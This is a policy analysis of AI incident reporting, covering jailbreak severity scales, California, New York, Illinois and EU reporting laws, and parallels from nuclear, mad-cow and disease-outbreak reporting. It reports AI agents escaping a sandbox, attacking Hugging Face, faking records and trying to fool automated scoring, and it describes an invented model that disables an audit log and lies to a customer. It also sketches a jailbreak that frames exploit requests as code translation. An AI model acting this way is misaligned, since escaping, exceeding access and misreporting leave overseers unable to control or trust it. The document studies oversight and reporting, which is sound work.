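Muddy Waters was therefore right about the flaws but much too pessimistic about the immediate consequences. Its founder, Carson Block, said that St. Jude would not have fixed the flaws without publicity (HIPAA Journal), and the neglected 2014 analysis makes that believable. A regulator would have left a real fault in place if it had dismissed the report because of who wrote it, but it might have taken useful devices away from patients if it had accepted the forecasts.

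Competitors' complaints about generic drugs have a worse record. The maker of a brand-name drug can petition the FDA to refuse or delay a cheaper copy, usually by questioning whether it is safe or works in the same way. The FDA has turned down most of these petitions, but even a failed one can be profitable if it delays the copy by a few months. In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a pending petition unless public health required it. Under a similar rule for AI, an official could act at once on a serious danger, but a complaint alone could not keep a rival's model offline.

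### How exaggeration leads developers to say less

Rivals can exaggerate an incident they did not find themselves by taking the developer's own report and describing it in more alarming terms. A developer that expects this will raise its estimate of q, the chance that reporting leads to withdrawal.

Exaggeration also makes withdrawal more likely when a concealed incident comes out in some other way, but this adds less to the expected cost of silence than to that of reporting, unless discovery is certain. Suppose exaggeration adds ten percentage points to the chance of withdrawal in both cases. For the invented model family, the expected cost of reporting rises by 600 million dollars. The expected cost of silence rises by only 120 million, because a concealed incident has a one-in-five chance of coming out.

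According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order that it could discourage developers from being open with the government. A cautious developer might still report an incident but leave out the transcripts and examples that a rival could quote. Officials would then have less evidence to check the rival's version against, making it easier for the rival to exaggerate.

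### Replication, and comparison with other models

Independent testing can settle part of a dispute over severity with evidence. CNAS proposes that two American agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. The agencies would also control what becomes public. Such testing could have established which model produced Pliny's outputs and whether Fable's help repairing code was a serious bypass.

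But both agencies had ties to the government's side of the June dispute, so a developer might trust the result more if a body outside the American government, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, repeated the tests.

Officials may also act before anyone has checked a report. The FDA took four and a half months to confirm the flaws in St. Jude's transmitter, while the government acted against Fable within about a day of Amazon's call. Repeating a known prompt should take hours or days, so officials could restrict a model briefly while testers check the report.

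Replication shows what a model does, but officials also need to know how much that helps an attacker. Testing other models helps answer this. If a free model can do the same thing, withdrawing one product achieves little. Anthropic made this argument in June. The Amazon report would have looked more serious if no other model had found the same software flaws.

The argument has a weakness, because the standard of comparison moves as models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, since every scanner detects the flaw. Discounting the jailbreak is reasonable when people have had years to fix the flaw. But if five developers release models with a new and dangerous ability in the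 same month, each can argue that the other four models already offer it, even though the public is in more danger than before.

### Two severity scales

Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks after Fable's return. It has four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many kinds of target or task it works on
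- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

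CNAS proposes four axes for judging a jailbreak's severity, but doesn't combine them into a numerical total. Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on, and depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material or behaviour is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

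In a hypothetical example, a rival's security team finds that a model will write working attacks on one type of login flaw if the user presents the request as a translation between programming languages. The trick works throughout long tasks. Other public models can find these flaws but rarely write a working attack. An expert needs a day to make each attack usable. The team spent months finding the trick and has told only the developer.

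| Aspect of the jailbreak | Anthropic's criteria | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Help to an attacker | Capability gain: medium | Unlocks: medium |
| Range of uses | Breadth: low | Universality: medium, since it covers many prompts in one field |
| Work needed to use it | Ease of weaponization: low | No separate axis |
| Length of task | No separate criterion | Depth: high |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability: zero | Diffusion: low |

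Anthropic's scale would probably place this jailbreak towards the lower end, while an official using CNAS's axes might worry more because it works in long tasks. If the rival posted the prompt online, discoverability and diffusion would both rise to their highest values without any change in the model. A rival can therefore increase the danger of a jailbreak by publicising it, as well as exaggerate that danger.

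The developer and the rival would probably argue most about capability gain. The developer could say that other models already find the same flaws, and the rival could reply that those models don't write working attacks. On Anthropic's scale, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the whole finding CJS-0. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon bypass. If so, the bypass would probably have scored zero. The standard Anthropic proposed therefore favours its own side of a recent dispute, although most outside specialists who spoke publicly had also taken that side.

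### Who should do the scoring

The developer knows its safeguards best but wants a low score, and a competitor may want a high one. Anthropic's rule against lowering a score limits how far a developer can play down a jailbreak after the calculation, but it doesn't stop others from arguing for a higher score. Neither party should have the final say, so each could submit its scores with supporting evidence, and a neutral tester could examine the criteria on which they differ. In the example, the tester would mainly need to ask several models to write the same attacks, spending equal time and effort on each. If testers published their findings once it was safe, a company that regularly overstated or understated severity would become known for it.

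Neither scale suits a model that misbehaves without prompting, because both were designed for a different problem. When the invented server model disabled an audit log and misled its operators, there was no attacker and no technique to discover. Under a literal reading of Anthropic's scale, the incident would score zero for capability gain and therefore be rated CJS-0, however much damage the model could have done. CNAS's axes fit slightly better, since testers could assess how dangerous the behaviour was and whether it appeared in long tasks, but the diffusion axis still wouldn't apply.

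A scale for this kind of incident would need to cover how often the behaviour occurs, what the model's permissions allow it to damage, whether it hides what it has done and whether related models do the same. If competitors' models also disable logs, the incident is more serious, not less, because customers have fewer safe alternatives. The incident would also be harder to replicate, because a tester might run the same task a thousand times before the model misbehaved again, and would need the developer's help to recreate the original conditions.

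## Reporting laws and the incidents they leave out

A regulator that has never heard about an incident cannot ask the developer to help recreate it. Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents, but California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether the European law did.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Three American states have passed closely related laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's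 governor signed SB 315 in July, and some of its duties, including yearly outside audits, start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

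| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
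| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The states can fine only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine if it doesn't.

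The deadlines also start at different points. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company gains less by being slow to understand what it has seen.

A state report can be very short. It needs a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may add what it learns later but does not have to.

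The EU's voluntary code of practice requires much more of developers who sign it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, signatories must report incidents within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must report the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, and keep the records for at least five years. The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

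### What the states count as a critical safety incident

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident. An event qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
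- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

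Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a government would want a report before mass harm occurs, and would probably know about a disaster on that scale without one. Under this definition, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless somebody got hurt.

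### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so it could be reportable only under the deception category, and every element of that category can be disputed.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might equally have been using every available means to finish a task, and outsiders did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case for deception grew stronger in late August, when METR reported the faked records and the agents' attempts to fool the automated scoring. A developer could still call the fakes small experiments, or argue that "deception" attributes human intentions to software.

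The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped a sealed test environment, but they did it by exploiting a software flaw, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. Faking records is more like deception, but the fake records may not have defeated any safeguard. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests. Because a model can hardly subvert monitoring that is switched off, a developer that monitors less has less to report.

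The exception for evaluations depends on what the test was for. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill with a benchmark called ExploitGym, and Arnold and Llerena reason that nobody designed this test to elicit a real attack on another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording, "designed to elicit this behavior", favours the narrower view. However, developers describe their own tests, and a company that called one a study of "autonomous offensive behaviour" could bring almost any misconduct within the exception.

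Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage fell so far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. There is a fair argument that the incident does satisfy it, since autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control are both on the statutory list of dangerous conduct, and the incident only has to demonstrate a higher risk, not cause the catastrophe. But the laws set no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer could say that the model was no more dangerous than it had already assumed, or that a repair had brought the risk back down.

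An incident is reportable only if all four of these elements are present. If a developer's lawyers gave each element a 60% chance of being met, and the chances were independent, the incident would have only a 13% chance of being reportable. The developer would have to investigate to settle these doubts, but it has no duty to report until it knows enough to settle them. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, since reports are meant to produce that information.

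California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). OpenAI and METR published their fullest findings 16 days later, so the state decided without the best evidence of deception. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". California's Attorney General has announced his own investigation of the attack. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition.

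The disabled audit log in the invented case falls outside the definition for a simpler reason. The model lied to a customer, and the definition covers only deception of the developer. None of the three states would require a report, even if all five models in the family tended to do the same.

A narrow definition may also make honest reporting riskier for developers. To report an incident under the deception category, a developer has to explain that its model demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Few statements seem more likely to get a model family withdrawn. The report stays out of public records, but all three states allow officials to share it with other authorities. California and Illinois name the federal government, which ordered the withdrawal in June, as one of those authorities.

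Outsiders also can't tell what an absence of reports means. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed. If it has reviewed none, readers won't know whether developers had no qualifying incidents, interpreted the definition narrowly or broke the law.

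### The European investigation

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act required it to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is also unclear whether the Act applies, since it regulates models placed on the European market and nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never sold.

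The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic's request concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain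 under human direction’*, 2026). At the end of November Fischer and Presta still described OpenAI's duty to report the attack as unclear.

OpenAI has also reported an incident that did no damage. Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and in September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). OpenAI seems willing to file in Europe even when it is unclear whether it has to, but a report filed about four months after the event is little help to anyone who needed a prompt warning.

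A developer deciding whether to follow OpenAI's example would see that reporting led to questions, not a withdrawal. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers, and requesting information is only the first. The AI Office can next evaluate the model, and the Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 of the Act. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers to the first questions can be fined, so a mildly worded account becomes riskier once the AI Office starts asking.

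### Fines beside the cost of a withdrawal

The earlier cost comparison assumed a fine for concealment (F) of $1 billion. From 2027, a developer that hides one incident from all three states will face fines of at most $3 million for a first offence. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, that adds $600,000 to the expected cost of concealment. If there is only a 13% chance that the definition required the developer to report the incident, it adds about $78,000.

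The European maximum is far larger, at $1.2 billion for a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, which is somewhat below Anthropic's annualized revenue in June. The figures below are in billions of dollars and keep the other assumptions of the invented example, including a safe harbour that removes every downside of reporting except the risk of withdrawal.

| At stake | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence, state fines only | Cost of silence, EU maximum only |
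|---|---|---|---|
| One model (L = 1) | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Model family (L = 6) | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Under the state fines, concealing an incident costs a developer less than reporting it, even when only one model is at stake. The earlier finding that a safe harbour could make reporting worthwhile for a single model therefore depended on a fine hundreds of times larger than any state can impose. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to make reporting worthwhile when one model is at stake, but not when the whole model family is. It is the only one of these penalties that rises with the developer's turnover, but turnover would have to reach 180 billion dollars before the fine outweighed the risk of a family-wide withdrawal. The calculation assumes that the EU would impose its maximum fine and that the incident was clearly reportable.

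The state laws can still matter to developers that care about obeying the law, or about how a conviction for hiding an incident would look to customers. For these companies, a clear duty to report would probably matter much more than the size of the fine, because an unclear duty gives them an honest reason to stay silent.

### What securities law adds

Under rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company's finances. Anthropic became subject to such rules when it listed its shares in November.

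This duty comes closer than the state laws to addressing the problem of model families, because investors would care about an incident that threatened a whole product line even if nobody had been hurt. But the company decides whether the incident is material, and it may reason that a fault nobody else knows about is unlikely to lead to a withdrawal. Misleading output from a model, such as a false account of a log given to a customer, may not count as a cybersecurity incident. The disclosure is also public, so rivals and customers read it at the same time as officials, which could raise q.

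All 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing if it involved no data breach, investor impact or harm to consumers.

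### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A developer would then have to report even a blocked command that would have erased a customer's backups. GovAI also recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of documents they publish for five years, but not the logs an investigator would need.

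GovAI would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigator appointed under a legal duty could have examined OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the test continue, which METR's agreed questions did not cover. GovAI would also pilot waiving penalties for those who report early.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. Such events include unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and failures of safeguards. Deception or loss of control would still trigger a report but would no longer be required. They want regulators to be able to adjust the list of reportable events and demand details afterwards. New York's office can already consider additional reporting requirements. California's law provides for a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier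 model and a frontier developer, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The request may reflect what OpenAI learned in July. A wider reporting duty would also suit OpenAI, which has already disclosed its worst known incidents, because its rivals would have to disclose theirs.

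### Costs, noise and less testing

Wider reporting duties would produce many more reports. Wei and Heim cite an upper estimate of 300 near misses per harmful event. If that held for AI, 20 harmful incidents a year would come with up to 6,000 near misses. Officials would also need rules for counting them, since 1,200 agents on one message board could count as one incident or 1,200. A small state office might miss the important report among the trivial ones, and paperwork would take up time that developers' engineers could spend on repairs. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief notices, periodic reports and anonymised totals for most events, with fast and detailed reports only for the most serious. This would answer much of the objection about paperwork and trivial reports.

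The effect on testing is harder to deal with. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that a duty triggered by a risk assessment rewards companies for skipping the assessment or doing it badly. SB 53 already imposes such a duty by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the invented example, not testing was already the cheapest choice, and the second cheapest was to test and keep quiet. A wide and well-enforced duty removes that second choice, which at least let the developer find and repair the fault. Minimum testing standards would make up for only part of this loss.

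Routine reporting could make each report less alarming. If officials received 1,000 notices a year and ordered withdrawals after ten of them, the average risk of withdrawal would be 1% per notice. But a developer usually has some idea whether its own incident would lead to a withdrawal. Broader reporting requirements would therefore do more to encourage reports of minor incidents and near misses than of serious incidents.

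### Bills before Congress

No federal law clearly requires developers to report AI breakouts. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make them report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Because developers would have to report even attempts, the bill would avoid most of the arguments over injury, deception and catastrophic risk that kept the Hugging Face attack outside California's law. It would probably also cover the incident in which a model disabled its customer's audit log, depending on whether "human oversight" includes oversight by customers.

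A Senate proposal would instead require AI companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary of Commerce could demand evidence of their precautions, which could reveal incidents that a developer had recorded but never reported. But the Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so having to give it these records would give developers another reason to keep fewer of them, unless the law specified what they must preserve.

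## Other industries where one report could stop everything

Duties to report AI incidents are too new to show what companies do when a report threatens a whole product line. Nuclear operators, cattle farmers, aircraft makers and governments facing epidemics have longer experience of deciding whether to report such problems, and some of them kept quiet.

### Hidden cracks at Tokyo Electric

In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran 17 nuclear reactors at three power stations. Since the late 1980s, inspections had found cracks in many of the reactors, often in the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel and directs the cooling water. Staff had left many of the cracks out of the company's records and had not told the government about them.

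TEPCO eventually reviewed 29 suspect cases and found misconduct in 16 of them. According to TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, the English versions of some inspection reports mentioned cracks that the Japanese versions left out. At one reactor, staff clamped a cracked part of the emergency cooling system and painted the clamps black so that nobody would notice them. At another, staff used a metal plate to hide cracks during a government inspection.

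A former employee of an inspection contractor reported an allegation about TEPCO to the government in July 2000. The regulator took two years to make it public. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004) attributes the delay to the age of the events and poor records. Critics of the industry also complained that an official had contacted TEPCO to ask whether the allegation was true, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan*.

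The regulator concluded that the cracks posed no immediate risk, and they alone did not close all 17 reactors. But in October 2002 it emerged that TEPCO had also faked leak tests at one Fukushima reactor in 1991 and 1992, to make its containment (the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident) look tighter than it was. The regulator suspended that reactor for a year and asked for leak tests on all the others, and by April 2003 every TEPCO reactor was shut. They restarted one by one, after safety checks and talks with local communities. Japan's nuclear plants ran at an average of more than 80% of capacity in the years up to 2001, but at only 59.7% in the 2003 financial year.

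TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and local mayors cancelled agreements to let the company burn a new type of fuel (Nuclear Engineering International). Kuroda (2004), a TEPCO manager, acknowledged in *Lessons Learned from the TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal* that the company also faced a possible power shortage in the summer of 2003. If TEPCO had reported honestly, it would have faced a series of separate repairs. Once the deception came out, nobody could rely on the records of any TEPCO reactor, so the regulator had a reason to check them all.

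### Whether the rules encouraged the hiding

Maintenance staff wanted to restart each reactor on schedule and expected a report to delay the restart, according to TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*. The company blamed an unclear threshold for reporting, slow approval of new repair methods, and technical standards that dated from when each plant was commissioned. Those standards made no allowance for wear, so a crack of any size meant repairing or replacing the part, as the Failure Knowledge Database's *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant* explains. An American code for judging such cracks had existed since 1972.

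The Japanese government also listed the lack of criteria for acceptable cracks among the causes. Both the government and TEPCO stood to gain from this explanation, since a bad rule makes the people who broke it look less dishonest. But it has some independent support, because three other Japanese utilities, with different managers but under the same rule, also had unreported cracks (Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*).

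The explanation fits the worst cases less well. The leak tests had a clear numerical limit, and TEPCO faked the results anyway. At three reactors, the hidden cracks ran almost all the way around a shroud. Nuke Info Tokyo reported that the new standard would let a reactor run with cracks up to half the circumference, so these would probably have needed repair under either rule. The old rule gave engineers a reason to hide harmless cracks, and that habit may have made it easier to hide serious ones.

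Since October 2003, Japanese nuclear plant operators have had to look for cracks with ultrasound as part of inspections held at least every 13 months. An operator that finds a crack must estimate how fast it will grow and whether the part will stay strong enough, then record and report the assessment. If the part passes, it can stay in service with the crack. The government also raised the maximum fine on a company for serious violations to 100 times the fine on an individual.

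Engineers had started drafting this standard around 1993 and published it in 2000, so the scandal only hastened its adoption. A former TEPCO vice-president said that Japan had gone without such a standard because of the public mood against nuclear power. Fukushima's prefectural assembly voted to oppose the standard even after the scandal. Adopting a graded rule means asking the public to accept equipment with known faults, and people may be least willing to do so just after learning that a company lied.

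It is hard to tell whether the new standard made operators more honest. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 more falsifications, all between 1977 and 2002 (Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*). The lack of later cases is encouraging, but TEPCO compiled the list itself, and Japan had also tightened penalties and record-keeping when it relaxed the rule on cracks.

### One cow in Alberta

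On 20 May 2003 a Canadian cow tested positive for BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease linked to a rare, fatal illness in people. Le Roy and Klein's *Apocalypse Cow* reports that 34 countries banned Canadian cattle and beef. Canada exported beef and cattle worth 1.8 billion Canadian dollars that year, half its recent average (House of Commons of Canada's *AGRI Committee Report*). Canada had little standing to complain, because it had banned beef from any country with a single case. The Western Producer's *Old BSE policy haunts Canada* (2003) quotes a risk specialist who said nobody had thought about the economic danger of this "one-case-and-you're-out policy".

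Canada's testing programme worked and nobody hid the cow, but the whole industry suffered when the infection was found. Farmers soon had a phrase for hiding a sick cow instead, "shoot, shovel and shut up". Canadian Poultry's *All Things Considered* calls this the best personal decision for the farmer and the worst in every other way. The farmer was also very unlikely to be caught, because BSE can be confirmed only from the brain of a dead animal and a buried cow leaves no sample.

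Canada had to test far more cattle to win back its markets, so it raised its yearly testing target from 8,000 to 30,000. It also began paying farmers, who in Alberta received $225 per sample (Alberta Agriculture), $150 of it from the province. The Western Producer (2005) reported that Alberta had tested 16,000 animals by late May 2005, well above its full-year target of 10,425.

Alberta stopped its $150 payment in September 2011, and the number of samples nationwide fell from 33,458 in 2011 to 27,371 in 2012, according to The Western Producer's *Canada misses its surveillance target* (2013). The drop suggests that the payments worked, but other things also affected the numbers. Alberta had narrowed the rules on eligible animals in 2008, according to Alberta Agriculture and Rural Development's *Overview of the Canada and Alberta BSE Surveillance Program*. Officials expected the number of samples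 to halve, but it fell further, even though the payment had not changed. Farmers lacked records of their animals' ages, and high beef prices made selling an old cow more attractive. Alberta removed the upper age limit in November 2012. Canada collected 24,029 samples in the first nine months of 2013, a pace of about 32,000 a year, even though Alberta had not restored the payment.

The Government of Saskatchewan surveyed people about why cattle producers did not submit samples for BSE testing (*BSE Survey Results*). Low pay and worry about a positive result tied as the top reasons for producers in general, each chosen by 59% of the 145 people who answered. Asked about their own reasons, 43% chose low pay and only 28% chose worry. Respondents may have overestimated their neighbours' fears or been reluctant to admit their own. The percentages are rough because a few respondents had no cattle.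 One respondent refused to be "responsible for destruction of cattle industry", a worry that a payment of $75 or $225 does not address.

Still, farmers kept cooperating. Canada confirmed 18 BSE cases in its own herd between 2003 and 2011, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Evaluation of the Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Management Program* (2014). The first case had already done the worst damage, so each later one could do less.

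The international rules had also changed so that Canada risked its exports by testing too few cattle. From 2007 the World Organisation for Animal Health recognised Canada as a "controlled risk" country, a status that depended on its surveillance and could survive further cases. A points system gave Canada more credit for testing the cattle most likely to have the disease. A four-year-old cow with suspicious nervous symptoms earned 1,741 points, while a healthy yearling at routine slaughter earned at most 0.01. A regulator could similarly let an AI model family stay in service only if its developer kept testing the models and uses most likely to go wrong, so that the developer could no longer protect the family by avoiding tests.

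### Paying for the loss

Paying a farmer to submit a sample is different from paying for the animals that officials destroy if the sample is positive. The American campaign against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, offers more direct evidence on the second kind of payment. The economists Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm found that confirmed cases rose when compensation was high relative to the market price of sheep. This suggests that farmers respond to money, though paying them more than the market price also gives them less reason to keep the disease out.

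The timing of compensation can matter as much as the amount. Britain pays poultry farmers for healthy birds that it culls because of bird flu, but not for birds that are already sick or dead. A farmer who waits while the infection spreads can therefore claim for fewer birds.

Money only partly explains whether farmers report disease. *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* found that farmers' knowledge and non-economic values mattered as well as their finances. French cattle farmers often fail to report abortions, a possible sign of the infection brucellosis, even though a report does not put the farm in isolation. *Why do farmers and veterinarians not report all bovine abortions* recommends a better definition of a suspected case, more time to report and more support. Some AI incidents would probably also go unreported even if developers had nothing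 to fear from reporting, because reports take effort and the definitions are unclear.

Under the invented figures for a model family, with penalties waived, reporting costs the developer 1.8 billion dollars on average and silence costs 0.92 billion. The government could make the two equal by promising to refund about 49% of the loss from any withdrawal that followed the developer's own report. It would then pay about 2.9 billion for each such withdrawal. Canada's agriculture department received about the same sum, in Canadian dollars, to deal with BSE, but it was helping thousands of farmers who had mostly done nothing wrong. Voters would be less willing to compensate one large company for a fault in its own product. A fund paid for by all developers might be easier to defend, and would give them a reason to care about each other's safeguards.

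### Outbreaks, sanctions and vaccines

A country that reports an outbreak of disease may lose trade and tourism. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease cost it in health and productivity. China knew in November 2002 of the outbreak that became SARS but did not report it to the World Health Organization until the following February.

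Both examples come from Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, who built a model of the decision. A country that detects an outbreak can report it, which brings medical aid from the WHO and sanctions from trading partners, or stay silent and receive neither. Let e₀ be the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without aid, e₁ the chance with aid, Y the country's loss from an epidemic and S the cost of the sanctions. The country reports if

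S ≤ (e₀ − e₁)Y

Suppose aid would cut the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 10%, and an epidemic would cost the country $5 billion. Reporting then pays only if the sanctions cost less than $1.5 billion.

The model implies that paying a country to look for disease does not persuade it to report, because it decides whether to report after it has looked. It also implies that sanctions on countries that have reported nothing can increase reporting, because silence is then penalized too. Better diagnostic tests can reduce reporting, because trading partners impose heavier sanctions after a more reliable positive result and are less suspicious of a country that stays silent. Similarly, if researchers developed a more reliable test for whether an AI fault came from a shared base model, developers with such faults might have more to fear from reporting them.

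*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines whether incentives affected how 54 African countries reported meningitis. After a 1987 outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required vaccination and reportedly focused its checks on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. In 1996, governments gained a reason to report when an international programme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic.

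The researchers tracked which countries reported any cases each year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting each year, relative to the earlier trend. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting, an additional 6.2% started each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change in trend. Using measles as a comparison reduced the first effect to 3.4 percentage points, which was only weakly significant, but slightly increased the second.

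The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Countries outside the belt could more credibly claim to have no cases than those in it, which fits Dye's theory that silence is safest for those who might plausibly have nothing to report.

The study measured reports, not actual outbreaks, and the WHO standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine programme began. But better methods should have helped most inside the belt, and reporting rose more outside it. Incentives are therefore a good explanation, though the researchers caution that they cannot prove causation. *Concealing Disease*, which analysed outbreak reporting from 1996 to 2014, also found evidence that unwillingness affects how promptly states report.

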